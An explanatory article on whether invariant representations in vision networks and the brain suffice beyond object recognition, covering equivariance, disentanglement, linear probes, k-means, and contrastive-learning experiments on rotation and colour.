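# Whether Invariant Representations Are Enough for Tasks Other Than Recognising Objects

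## Background: invariant, equivariant and factorised representations

In machine learning and neuroscience, a representation is the list of numbers, or the pattern of neural activity, that a system uses to encode an input. A computer stores a photograph of a mug as a grid of pixel values, often more than a hundred thousand. An image-recognition network converts the grid into a much shorter list, typically several hundred to a few thousand numbers, and uses that list to identify the object as a mug. Engineers also call this list an embedding.

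Researchers have long disagreed about what the list should contain. A system that only has to name the object can ignore the mug's orientation, colour and position, and one view is that a good representation discards them. The opposing view is that the same system will eventually face a task that depends on them, and that a representation without them will then be useless.

*Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (Liu, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) divides a model into an encoder, which maps the input to a representation, and a decoder, which maps the representation to an answer, such as the word "mug" or an angle in degrees. Neuroscientists usually call the decoder a readout. Several readouts can share one encoder, but none can recover information that the encoder has dropped.

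An object's identity is which object or category it is. A photographed mug is still a mug if someone turns it, moves the lamp or paints it blue. Pose, lighting and colour are non-identity attributes because they can change while identity stays the same. A transformation is a change to the input that alters one of these attributes but not the identity.

Which attributes are a nuisance depends on the task. Desjardins, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling*, give the example of face photographs. Identity is irrelevant to a system that recognises expressions, even though it may well affect the pixels most, whereas expression is the nuisance for a system that recognises people. A single task can also require a system to respond to some changes and ignore others. Liu and colleagues describe a program that draws a box around a brain tumour.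 The box has to move with the tumour, but a change of scanner should make no difference.

### Invariance and equivariance

Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022), in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, take their definitions from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Here x is an image, g is a transformation, and g·x is the transformed image. The transformations form a group G, which means that applying any two in succession is equivalent to applying a single transformation in the group, that each can be undone by a transformation in the group, and that doing nothing is also in the group. For example, rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four.

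A map F is invariant if F(g·x) = F(x) for every g in G and every x, so transforming the input does not change the output. A map H is equivariant if H(g·x) = g·H(x), so transforming an image and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then transforming the representation. The g on the right-hand side acts on the representation, and its effect there may look quite different from its effect on pixels. For example, rotating a picture by a quarter-turn could reorder the entries of its representation, provided the reordering is the same for every picture.

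A four-pixel image is enough to illustrate this. Its top row has brightness values 9 and 4, and its bottom row has 1 and 2, so the values clockwise from the top left are 9, 4, 2, 1. The encoder H is a crude edge detector that subtracts from each pixel the value of the next pixel clockwise. The readout F returns the largest number in the resulting list.

| Clockwise rotation | Corners | Representation H | Readout F | Place of the largest number |
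|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 9, 4, 2, 1 | 5, 2, 1, −8 | 5 | first |
| 90° | 1, 9, 4, 2 | −8, 5, 2, 1 | 5 | second |
| 180° | 2, 1, 9, 4 | 1, −8, 5, 2 | 5 | third |
| 270° | 4, 2, 1, 9 | 2, 1, −8, 5 | 5 | fourth |

Each quarter-turn shifts the representation one place along, so H is equivariant. The readout gives 5 every time, so the whole system is invariant. Any equivariant encoder H followed by an invariant readout F gives an invariant system, because F(H(g·x)) = F(g·H(x)) = F(H(x)). The first step uses the equivariance of H, and the second uses the invariance of F. If H is not equivariant, the system may not be invariant. For example, if H only set the first corner to zero, the largest remaining number would be 4 for the upright image and 9 after a quarter-turn.

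An equivariant encoder therefore costs a recogniser nothing, since the readout can do the discarding. A second readout can use the same list to report the orientation, from the place of the largest number. The reverse is impossible: nobody can get the orientation back from the number 5. (Some images defeat any encoder. A blank square looks the same at all four rotations.)

Liu and colleagues note that invariance is formally a special case of equivariance. If g leaves the representation unchanged, the second equation becomes the first. Writers who contrast the two terms use "equivariant" to mean that the representation does change.

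### Factorised and disentangled codes

Objects vary in several properties at once, and a representation can encode those properties in different ways. Suppose that mugs vary only in size, s, and hue, c, where c is an angle between 0 and 90 degrees on the colour wheel. Suppose also that the representation has two units, each holding one number.

In the simplest code, (s, c), one unit carries the mug's size s and the other carries its hue c. This code is disentangled, meaning that each attribute has its own unit or small group of units. The size unit is invariant to hue and the hue unit is invariant to size, while the pair keeps both attributes. In the code (s + c, s − c), both units mix the two attributes, but a change in size always moves the point along one diagonal of the plane and a change in hue always moves it along the other. The size can be recovered by adding the two numbers and halving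 the result. This code is factorised, because the attributes lie along non-overlapping directions, but it is not disentangled, because those directions do not line up with single units.

An equivariant code need not be factorised. In the code (s cos c, s sin c), hue c sets the direction of an arrow and size s sets its length. Doubling the size doubles the arrow's length whatever the hue, and changing the hue by ten degrees rotates the arrow by ten degrees whatever the size, so the code is equivariant to both changes. But growth moves the point rightwards for a mug with a hue of 0 degrees and upwards for one at 90, so size has no fixed direction, and no weighted sum of the two numbers gives the size. A code can also be factorised without being equivariant. For example, one unit could hold 0 for small mugs and 1 for large ones, while the other holds hue. Enlarging every mug by a fifth would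 leave some small mugs at 0 and change others to 1, so no single rule describes what enlargement does to the code.

The literature uses these words less strictly, and Liu and colleagues observe that disentanglement still lacks a widely accepted definition. In *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio (2013) considers a representation disentangled if a simple transformation, for instance a linear one, can recover each factor, ideally from only a few elements. Higgins and colleagues require the representation to split into subspaces that each change under only one kind of transformation. The kinds of transformation must then commute, as resizing and recolouring a mug do, so that their order doesn't affect the result. Higgins and colleagues find "disentangled-like" qualities even in brain activity whose directions are not aligned with individual neurons, which counts as a factorised code under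 the stricter definitions.

### Testing a representation: the linear probe and k-means

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe, the most common tool for finding out what a representation encodes. The experimenter keeps a trained network's weights fixed and collects the representation h of each image, a list of numbers, at some layer. A separate classifier, softmax(Wh + b), then learns to predict a label from h. W is a table of weights with one row per class, b is a list of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Because the probe can do little more than add up weighted numbers, success on new images shows that the representation already contained the label in an accessible form. For a quantity such as an angle, the experimenter fits a weighted sum to the quantity and reports R², the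 share of its variation that the prediction accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success. Alain and Bengio found that probes for object category did better at deeper layers. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block of layers. Processing an image cannot add information about what it shows, so the pixels must already have contained the category in a form that a weighted sum could not use.

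The other recurring test, k-means clustering, uses no labels. It starts from k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. To score the result, experimenters pair groups with true categories in whichever one-to-one way gives the best agreement. Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023), in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, write the score as

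ACC = max over Π of (1/N) Σᵢ 1{ŷᵢ = Π(yᵢ)},

where N is the number of images, ŷᵢ is the group that k-means gives image i, yᵢ is its true category, Π is a pairing of categories with groups, and 1{…} counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With ten equally common categories, random assignment scores about 10%.

The two tests can give opposite results for the same representation. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of red mugs, blue mugs, red bowls and blue bowls, with mugs and bowls 10 units apart along one direction of the representation and red and blue 1 unit apart along another. A probe for colour puts all its weight on the second direction and makes no mistakes. But k-means groups points by straight-line distance, so the larger gap dominates. With k = 2, splitting by object leaves each point at a squared distance of 0.25 from its centre, while splitting by colour leaves it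 at 25. The algorithm therefore separates mugs from bowls. Each group is half red and half blue, so the score for colour is 50%, which is chance.

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) report something close to this in DINOv3, a large vision network trained without labels. They rendered cartoon scenes of four people and two animals and probed the network for the twelve numbers that fix where the figures stand. The probes reached an average R² of 0.88. When they instead predicted the representation from the positions, the positions accounted for only 0.18 of its variance. Twelve numbers could never have accounted for all of it (the ceiling in one of the two sets of scenes was 0.61), but most of what varied in DINOv3's output was something other than the figures' positions. In a control experiment, the same network with random, untrained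 weights reached an R² of 0.66 once they had tuned the probe, which shows that a probe with enough numbers to combine can recover a good deal of information that training did not put there.

The choice of test can change which network looks best. Gwilliam and Shrivastava (2022), in *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised*, ran linear probes and k-means on the same frozen networks, with object category as the target. On photographs of 100 types of aircraft, three networks trained without labels scored higher than one trained with labels under linear probing. Under k-means, the network trained with labels came first, with 15.7% against 13.9% for the best of the others. The linear probe included a step that rescales the features, which evens out the differences in spread that k-means depends on.

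Probes and clustering also differ in their need for labels. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a 2025 comparison of probes and label-free clustering on the same layers, describes the probe as blind without labels. An experimenter using a probe has to decide beforehand to look for colour. Clustering shows what stands out when nobody has specified an attribute, but k-means returns a single grouping, which cannot match two unrelated attributes at once. A low clustering score for colour may therefore mean only that the clusters followed shape instead. Vaze and colleagues found that removing the directions of greatest variance and clustering again can reveal other attributes.

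A report that a network "ignores" pose can mean three things. Pose may be absent from the representation, so that no readout can recover it. It may be present but hard to read, so that a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds. Or it may be present but outweighed by identity, so that a linear probe succeeds but k-means still clusters by identity. Only the first case is invariance as defined by F(g·x) = F(x).

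### From invariance to untangling and disentangling

Computer vision engineers adopted invariance as a goal early and for years designed invariant features by hand. Neuroscientists built the same aim into models of the ventral stream, the chain of visual brain areas that supports object recognition. HMAX, one of the best known of these models, alternates layers that match patterns with layers that keep only the strongest of several neighbouring responses, which makes the output insensitive to small shifts in position and size. It achieved only modest invariance. In *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human*, Ghodrati, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2014) found that HMAX and similar models matched human performance only when the objects varied little.

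DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, proposed a different goal for recognition, which was to untangle object manifolds. An object's manifold is the curved surface that all its images, across poses, positions and sizes, form in the space of neural responses. At the retina, the manifolds of two faces are like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, distinct but impossible to separate with a flat cut. DiCarlo and Cox simulated two ways that inferior temporal (IT) cortex, at the end of the ventral stream, could untangle them. When every neuron responded to identity alone, as in the textbook account, each manifold collapsed to a point. When neurons preferred one face but also responded less as its pose or position changed, the manifolds were flat and aligned, and a simple readout could recover pose as well as identity. The simulation assumed these response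 patterns and did not derive them from images, so it shows that such a code would work, but not how the brain might compute it. Five years later, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, still called the algorithm "little-understood".

Machine-learning researchers reached a similar position under the name of disentangling. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, say that disentangling differs from invariance because it preserves information. Invariant features are deliberately insensitive to some variations, which is safe only if the designer knows that those variations will never matter. That is often hard to know in advance, especially when one set of features has to serve several tasks. The paper advises disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. Ten years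 later, Higgins and colleagues went further, concluding that a fully invariant representation would let a system classify robots but never group them by the shape of their arms.

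## The argument that an invariant code can only classify

Higgins and colleagues make the argument with a drawing of two classes of cartoon robot. Robots in both classes vary in the shape of their heads, arms and legs. Robots in one class also have bodies, which vary in shape too, and robots in the other have none. The drawing shows one code for the start of visual processing and two rival proposals for the code at the end.

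Initially, the manifolds of the two classes are tangled. They carry information about both class and arm shape, but no simple readout can extract it, and a single neuron responds to robots of both classes. In the "exemplar" proposal, later processing collapses each manifold to a point. Classification is then trivial, since every robot with a body has one code and every robot without a body has another. For the same reason, the code doesn't distinguish a long-armed robot from an otherwise identical short-armed one, and Higgins and colleagues call any task other than classification "impossible".

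In the "axis" proposal, later processing separates the two manifolds without collapsing them, and aligns them so that a change of arm shape moves the code in the same direction for either class. A readout can then classify a robot by its manifold, or group robots of both classes by their position along the arm direction. A complicated enough readout could also do this from the tangled code or the pixels, but only the axis code makes it easy.

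The drawing is not quite consistent about the exemplar code. In its sketch of a single neuron, the response peaks for one preferred robot and falls off as robots differ more from it. Such a neuron still carries information about arms. Suppose one neuron responds most to arms of length 2, and equally weakly to lengths 1 and 3. Another neuron that prefers length 4 will respond more to 3 than to 1, so the two responses together distinguish those lengths. DiCarlo and Cox's simulation, in which pose stayed readable from neurons that each preferred one face, also relied on graded responses. The argument therefore applies to manifolds that have collapsed to points, not to every code whose neurons have preferred objects.

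Higgins and colleagues accept that collapse does no harm in a system with a few fixed tasks. Someone counting the objects on a table, for example, can ignore their colours, their positions and the lighting. Like Bengio and colleagues, they object that nobody knows in advance which transformations are safe to discard when one representation has to serve many tasks. They add that some of the most successful deep networks end up with invariant representations, and they find it unsurprising that such networks struggle with new tasks. They also read recordings from face-selective neurons in monkeys as a sign that the brain uses an axis code. These claims about networks and brains have to be tested by experiment, but the claim that an invariant code rules out other tasks needs only a short proof.

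### Why no readout can recover the arms

Let F be an invariant encoder, so that F(g·x) = F(x), and let r be any readout at all, from a weighted sum to a deep network. The whole system computes h(x) = r(F(x)). Then

h(g·x) = r(F(g·x)) = r(F(x)) = h(x).

The readout receives the same list of numbers for an image and for every transformed version of it, so it has to give them all the same answer, no matter how big it is or how much data it is trained on.

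The set of all transformed versions of one input is called its orbit. Let a be the attribute that the readout should report, such as arm length, and let c be the single answer that the system gives throughout one orbit. The average squared error on that orbit is

E[(a − c)²] = Var(a) + (E[a] − c)²,

where the mean E and the variance Var count each version of the input as often as it occurs. The best choice of c is the mean, which removes the last term and leaves the variance. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove this and add up the orbits:

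error ≥ Σ P(O) · Var_O(a),

where P(O) is the probability that an input comes from orbit O, and Var_O(a) is the variance of the attribute within it. If the attribute is a category instead of a number, the best single answer is the commonest category in the orbit, and accuracy cannot exceed that category's share. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) restates both bounds.

Now suppose there are eight equally common robots in two classes, and each class has one robot with each of the arm lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4. The transformation lengthens the arms by one unit and turns length 4 back into length 1, so the orbit of a robot is the four robots of its class. If the code contains only the class, the guess at arm length that minimises the mean squared error is always 2.5, and that error is (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25)/4 = 1.25. A readout that must pick one of the four lengths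 is right 25% of the time, which is chance.

Both figures depend on the four lengths being equally common. Suppose 70% of the robots in one class have arms of length 1 and the other three lengths make up 10% each. A readout given only the class can now predict the length correctly for 70% of that class, and its squared error falls to 1.04, even though the code still contains nothing about the arms of any individual robot. A probe that beats chance on a supposedly invariant representation may therefore be using a correlation between the attribute and the object's identity, so a careful experimenter gives every object the same range of poses or colours.

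Wang and colleagues tested the category bound on printed digits. They built a network whose output cannot change when the image is flipped or rotated by 90 degrees. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so the bound for those two digits is 50%. The network scored 63% on 6s and 76% on 9s, against 95% and 96% for an ordinary image network. They suspect it exceeded the bound because an upside-down 9 is not quite a 6 in some fonts. On the other eight digits, the two networks scored within three percentage points of each other. An invariant code can therefore fail even at classification if the classes differ by one of the transformations it removes.

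### Four questions to ask of any code

An encoder can preserve information about arm length in a form that is hard to use. The table compares five codes for the same eight robots, with the class written as 0 or 1. Except in the clustering column, the entries are average squared errors in predicting arm length, so 0 is perfect and 1.25 is no better than always guessing 2.5.

| Code | Best readout of any kind | Linear probe | What k-means separates (k = 2) | Linear probe trained on class 0, tested on class 1 |
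|---|---|---|---|---|
| (class) | 1.25 | 1.25 | the two classes | 1.25 |
| (class, scrambled arm) | 0 | 1.25 | lengths 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 | 1.25 |
| (class, arm) | 0 | 0 | short arms from long | 0 |
| (10 × class, arm) | 0 | 0 | the two classes | 0 |
| (10 × class, arm if class 0, arm if class 1) | 0 | 0 | the two classes | 7.5 |

The scrambled code writes arm lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 2, 4, 1 and 3. A lookup table can undo this without error, but a weighted sum cannot recover the lengths at all, because the scrambled numbers have zero correlation with the real ones.

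The codes (class, arm) and (10 × class, arm) contain the same information, since dividing the first number of the second code by ten gives the first code. Clustering treats them differently because k-means splits the data along the larger gap, as it did with the mugs and bowls. With (class, arm), separating arm lengths 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 leaves a total squared distance of 4 from the groups' centres, and splitting by class leaves 10, so k-means splits by arm. With (10 × class, arm), the arm split leaves 202 and the class split still leaves 10, so k-means splits by class. The two splits tie when the classes are 2 units apart, and k-means splits by class when the gap is wider.

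The last code has three numbers. Arm length goes in the second place for class 0 and in the third place for class 1, and the unused place is zero. A probe trained on both classes predicts length perfectly by adding the two places. The third place is always zero in class 0, so a probe trained only on that class gives it no weight and predicts a length of 0 for every robot in class 1. Its squared error is 7.5, six times the error from guessing. The axis code in the robot drawing avoids this failure because its two manifolds line up.

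The three ways in which a network can "ignore" an attribute, together with the failure of the last code, give four questions to ask about any representation:

1. Is the attribute present at all, so that some readout can recover it?
2. Can a linear probe read it?
3. Does it weigh enough in the distances between points for clustering to find it?
4. Is it coded along the same direction for different objects? The usual test is to train a probe on some objects and try it on others.

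### What invariance buys

The main argument for invariance is that it reduces the number of training examples needed. In *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2013) note that a child or a monkey can learn to recognise something from a few examples, while the learning programs of the time needed large labelled collections. They conjecture that much of the difference comes from having to learn how an object's image changes with position, size and viewpoint. To illustrate this, they rendered three-dimensional models of cars and aeroplanes and used a very simple classifier, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. When viewpoint, size, position and lighting were the same in every image, one training image per class was enough for good performance. The task was much harder when all four varied.

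The reduction in training examples can be calculated for changes of position. *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio, 2015) considers an object that fills a small square somewhere in a larger image. If the image is 200 pixels wide and the object 20, the object has 100 possible places that don't overlap. A linear classifier has a separate weight for each of the 40,000 pixels, so training it on objects in one place doesn't help it classify them in another. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of dimensions the images occupy. Moving every object to the centre first cuts the dimensions from 40,000 to 400, and so reduces the examples needed by a factor of 100. In general, the factor is the square of the ratio of the two widths. Small deformations of the object spread the images over far fewer dimensions, so removing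 them would reduce the number of examples much less.

In the 2013 theory, pattern-matching and pooling of the kind HMAX uses have the same effect as centring. The system compares a new image with a remembered image patch stored in every position, then averages the match scores or takes the largest. The list of scores is equivariant and the pooled number is invariant, like the edge detector and its readout in the four-pixel example.

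The classifier needs fewer examples because pooling happens before it, but the system can still keep the unpooled scores, which weakens sample efficiency as a reason to discard anything. Anselmi and colleagues, for instance, allow intermediate layers to feed their own classifiers. Higgins and colleagues claim that networks with equivariant layers also need fewer examples. If a task has one mirror symmetry, a network that respects it has to learn only half of the possible inputs.

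A constant output is perfectly invariant but useless, so Anselmi and colleagues also require the code to be selective, meaning that two images may share a code only if one is a transformed version of the other. A code that is invariant to position and otherwise selective gives different outputs for long-armed and short-armed robots, so a readout can use it to group robots by arm length. The proof about arms applies only if the code also ignores changes in arm shape.

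In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021), Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues prove that a code of this kind is sufficient for a large family of tasks. They call two inputs equivalent if they differ only in ways that the user does not care about. A task is invariant if equivalent inputs always have the same answer, or the same probabilities for each answer. A maximal invariant, M, is a function that gives two inputs the same value exactly when they are equivalent, so it is both invariant and selective. Every invariant task can be done as well from M(x) as from x. The minimum number of bits needed to do all of these tasks this well is the entropy of M(x), its average information content.

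One of their examples is a series of coin flips. If every future question will ignore the order of the flips, storing the number of heads is enough. For 1,000 fair flips, that takes about 6 bits instead of 1,000. For the eight robots, the full description takes 3 bits, 1 for the class and 2 for the arm length. The class bit is enough to answer every question that depends on class alone.

Photographs can also be compressed heavily. Dubois and colleagues started from CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions, and added a compression step to its output. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the compressed codes were about a thousand times smaller than the usual JPEG files. A classifier trained on the codes scored 76.3%, against 76.1% for a strong network working from the original images. But all eight datasets in this experiment tested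 classification, which is the kind of task an invariant code should handle well.

The designer sets the family of tasks by choosing which changes to the training images the code should ignore. Dubois and colleagues trained a compressor on handwritten digits with three sets of such changes, each removing more information than the last. The codes took 185, 79 and 5.7 bits per image. Naming one of ten digits takes at least 3.3 bits, so the shortest code had little room for anything else, such as the slant of the writing.

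Dubois and colleagues describe the loss as "irrecoverable" and agree that it can be a problem if the tasks change. For example, a code that keeps only what a caption would mention may make it impossible to trace the outlines of objects. They suggest keeping one original copy of the data and compressing the duplicates. They therefore agree with Higgins and colleagues about what an invariant code can do, but disagree in practice about whether anyone can list the tasks in advance.

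Invariant codes can help with tasks other than classification. In *Symmetry and Complexity in Object-Centric Deep Active Inference Models*, Ferraro, Van de Maele and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict how an object would look from a new viewpoint, with an adjustable penalty on the complexity of the code. A higher penalty made the networks give the same code to more views of the object. They report that these more symmetrical codes helped a simulated robot to generalise from an example of how to grasp an object. This makes sense for a can, which is much the same to grip from any side. But the codes also lost surface detail, and those for a cracker box came to mix up its front and back. When the penalty was very high, every view had the same code.

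### Near-invariance and information held elsewhere

The proof requires exact invariance, which real systems seldom have. Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2015), in *The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex*, argue that the ventral stream's goal is an invariant code, but they define it with a tolerance:

|μ(g·x) − μ(x)| ≤ ε,

where μ is the code and ε is a small positive number. They have to allow some tolerance because one photograph of an unfamiliar object does not show its three-dimensional structure, so no encoder can work out exactly how the object will look after it turns. Experience with similar objects can fill part of the gap. In their simulations, stored views of turning faces improved the recognition of new faces from new angles, but did not help with objects of a different shape.

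An attribute can still be readable when ε is small. The code (class, arm/1000) changes by at most 0.003 when a robot's arm length changes, so it meets the definition with ε = 0.003. Yet a linear probe can recover the arm length exactly by multiplying the second number by 1,000. Only noise about as large as those differences, such as random variability in neurons, would hide it.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found something similar in trained networks. They merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 network on the five merged labels. By the end of training, the last-layer codes of images with the same label were bunched so tightly that they met the usual criteria for collapse to a point. But each of the five bunches contained two smaller ones, which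 matched the original categories. Yang and colleagues reduced the codes to two dimensions, ran k-means within each merged class, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting groups. It identified the ten original categories in new photographs with 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

In terms of the four questions, the original categories were present and linearly readable, but they had little effect on the distances. Clustering found them only because Yang and colleagues applied it to one merged class at a time. The result did not hold for VGG, another standard type of network, and it was weaker when the merged categories resembled each other. For example, in a network trained on broader groups of similar things, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed together, although both were separate from buses. The result also concerns only what the objects were,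 so it does not show that information about pose or lighting would survive in the same way.

The proof also covers only the representation that the readout receives. As Higgins and colleagues point out, other units in the same layer may keep an attribute that one group ignores. An attribute missing from a network's last layer may still be available in an earlier one. In the primate brain, a second visual pathway outside the ventral stream also carries information about where things are. An experiment that finds no trace of position in one layer or brain area therefore rules out only readouts that depend on that layer or area alone.

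## Contrastive networks trained to ignore rotation and colour

Contrastive learning trains a network, without labels, to give similar codes to altered copies of the same photograph and different codes to different photographs. Few other training methods reward invariance so directly, so these networks are a good test of whether real systems end up with the collapsed codes from the robot argument.

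### How contrastive training works

One of the best-known versions is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced. A training step has four parts:

1. The program draws a batch of photographs and makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of each. The alterations, called augmentations, usually include cropping, mirror flips, blurring, conversion to greyscale and colour jitter, which shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
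2. The main network, or backbone, turns each view into a representation, v.
3. A small extra network, the projection head, turns v into a second list of numbers, z, and scales it to length 1.
4. A loss function measures how well the z of one view picks out the other view of the same photograph, and the program adjusts both networks to lower the loss.

After training, engineers discard the head and use v.

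A common choice of loss is InfoNCE, which Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, write as

L = −log [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / (exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ)) ].

Here q is the z of one view, k⁺ is the z of the other view of the same photograph, and each k⁻ comes from a different photograph. The product q·k measures similarity and runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two lists are identical. The constant τ, the temperature, sets how much small differences in similarity matter.

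Suppose τ is 0.2 and there are two other photographs, each with a similarity of 0.1 to q. If the two matching views have a similarity of 0.9, the fraction is 0.96 and the loss is 0.04. If one view is upside down and this lowers their similarity to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.24. Training can lower it again by making z depend less on orientation. An attribute that the augmentations don't change is the same in both views and differs between photographs, so encoding it lowers the loss. The choice of augmentations therefore determines what the network is trained to ignore.

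Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network could match them by colour and learn little about shape. Colour jitter prevents this, but some tasks need colour. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) argue in *Planckian Jitter* that ignoring surface colour helps a network to recognise cars and chairs, which come in many colours, but is likely to hurt its recognition of birds or food, where colour is an important clue. They worked mainly with SimSiam, a related method that pulls matching views together but has no k⁻ terms. Their alternative to ordinary jitter recolours photographs only as natural changes of light would, so that a network can ignore the lighting and still encode the colour of a petal. Joining the resulting representation to one trained with ordinary jitter improved accuracy by more than 5% on several datasets.

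*Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (Zhang and Ma, 2022) reports that invariance to rotation helps with flowers but hurts most ImageNet categories, while invariance to colour does the opposite, so no single set of augmentations suits both.

### The rotation test of 2020

Xiao and colleagues measured what a network loses when one augmentation is added to its training. They trained a ResNet-50 on about 125,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet categories using MoCo, a contrastive method that uses a long queue of z lists from earlier photographs as k⁻. The network is small by current standards, and the test is now mainly of historical interest, but its design is unusually clean. They trained one linear probe to classify photographs as upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and another to identify the object in unrotated photographs.

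| Training | Rotation accuracy (chance 25%) | Object accuracy (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 72.3% | 83.7% |
| MoCo | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo with rotation added | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| The same, with one angle for both views | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| Leave-one-out method with rotation | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Adding rotation to the augmentations lowered MoCo's accuracy on the rotation task by 17.8 points, to 43.3%, and did not help with naming objects. Xiao and colleagues rotated the photographs at random, so an exactly invariant representation would have limited any readout to chance, about 25%. MoCo's lead over chance fell by about half, from 36 points to 18. Training had therefore reduced the information about rotation available to a linear probe without removing it, and a more flexible readout might have recovered more.

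The row with one angle for both views complicates the explanation. In that version, the program still rotated the training photographs, but it turned both views of each photograph by the same angle. Encoding orientation no longer raised the loss, and could even lower it, because orientation helped to distinguish a photograph from others at different angles. The probe still reached only 45.5%, so most of the fall happened without any pressure to match a photograph with a rotated copy. Xiao and colleagues conclude that changing the mix of training images can't easily repair the damage. Another possible reason for the fall is that a network trained only on upright photographs responds oddly to an upside-down one, which a probe can detect, and loses that response after training on photographs at every angle.

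The network trained with labels had the best rotation score, although naming objects doesn't obviously require encoding rotation. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) also reports that ordinary image classifiers carry information about the transformation applied to an image. In its experiment, adding extra numbers to a classifier's representation made the transformation much easier for a linear probe to decode, without changing any of the classifier's predictions. Classification accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a representation is invariant.

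### A separate space for each augmentation

The leave-one-out method keeps the augmentations but stops any one of them from affecting the whole representation. When the augmentations are rotation and colour, it makes four views of each photograph. The first is the query. The second, k₀, has a new rotation and new colours. The third, k_rot, keeps the query's rotation but has new colours, and the fourth, k_col, keeps the query's colours but has a new rotation.

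A shared backbone feeds three projection heads. One applies the ordinary loss, with k₀ as the match, and so favours invariance to everything. Another produces a space that is sensitive to rotation. Writing e(a, b) for exp(a·b/τ), its loss is

L_rot = −log [ e(q, k_rot) / (e(q, k_rot) + e(q, k₀) + e(q, k_col) + Σ e(q, k⁻)) ].

All four views show the same photograph, but only k_rot is sure to share the query's angle, so this head must encode rotation to pick it out. It can ignore colour, because k_rot and the query differ in colour. The remaining head does the same for colour, with k_col as the match. Training minimises the average of the three losses, so the backbone must keep both rotation and colour information for the heads that need it.

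With rotation as the separated augmentation, the backbone trained this way scored 65.2% on the rotation task, higher than MoCo trained without rotated images, and 80.2% on objects. Zhang and Ma object that the shared backbone still has the same invariances as before. The result suggests otherwise, at least for rotation, because the probe used the backbone's output and not the special head's.

Xiao and colleagues also tested the networks on species they had not been trained to name. The table gives linear-probe accuracy for 1,010 species from iNaturalist, 200 species of birds, and 102 kinds of flower with ten training examples each. For the last row, they joined the lists from the separate spaces instead of using the backbone.

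| Method | Augmentations tested | iNaturalist | Birds | Flowers | ImageNet objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | colour | 36.2% | 36.7% | 77.3% | 81.0% |
| Leave-one-out | colour | 41.2% | 40.1% | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Leave-one-out | rotation | 40.0% | 38.8% | 79.3% | 80.2% |
| Leave-one-out | both | 44.0% | 39.6% | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| Leave-one-out, spaces joined | both | 46.1% | 39.3% | 78.8% | 81.2% |

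When colour was the only augmentation being tested, separating it gained 5 points on iNaturalist and 3.4 on birds, but almost nothing on flowers. Some of the larger gains further down come from training on more kinds of augmentation. When Xiao and colleagues trained MoCo with colour, rotation and texture changes together, it reached 39.5% on iNaturalist, while the leave-one-out backbone reached 41.7% with the same three. On flowers the two were almost equal.

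With all three augmentations, the fully invariant space alone scored 38.5% on iNaturalist. Joining the colour-sensitive space to it raised this to 42.9%, and joining all three sensitive spaces raised it to 45.9%. A longer representation can itself improve a probe's accuracy, but a version of MoCo with equally long representations reached only 43.4%. The texture-sensitive space lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 44.1% on photographs degraded by noise, blur or bad weather, so invariance to texture was useful there.

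In all these transfer tests, the network has to name a species or an object. The results show that colour and orientation can help tell similar species apart, which is a weaker claim than the one about grouping robots by their arms. Only the rotation task directly tests an attribute other than identity, and separating the augmentation made the biggest difference on that task (65.2% against 43.3%).

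### Before and after the projection head

The probes in the rotation test use the backbone's representation, but the loss is applied to the output of the projection head. Chen and colleagues compared the two in SimCLR, after adding rotation to its augmentations. They trained small multilayer networks, which can recover some information that a weighted sum cannot, to identify which of four rotations an image had undergone. These networks were right 67.6% of the time using the backbone's representation and 25.6% of the time using the head's output, where chance is 25%.

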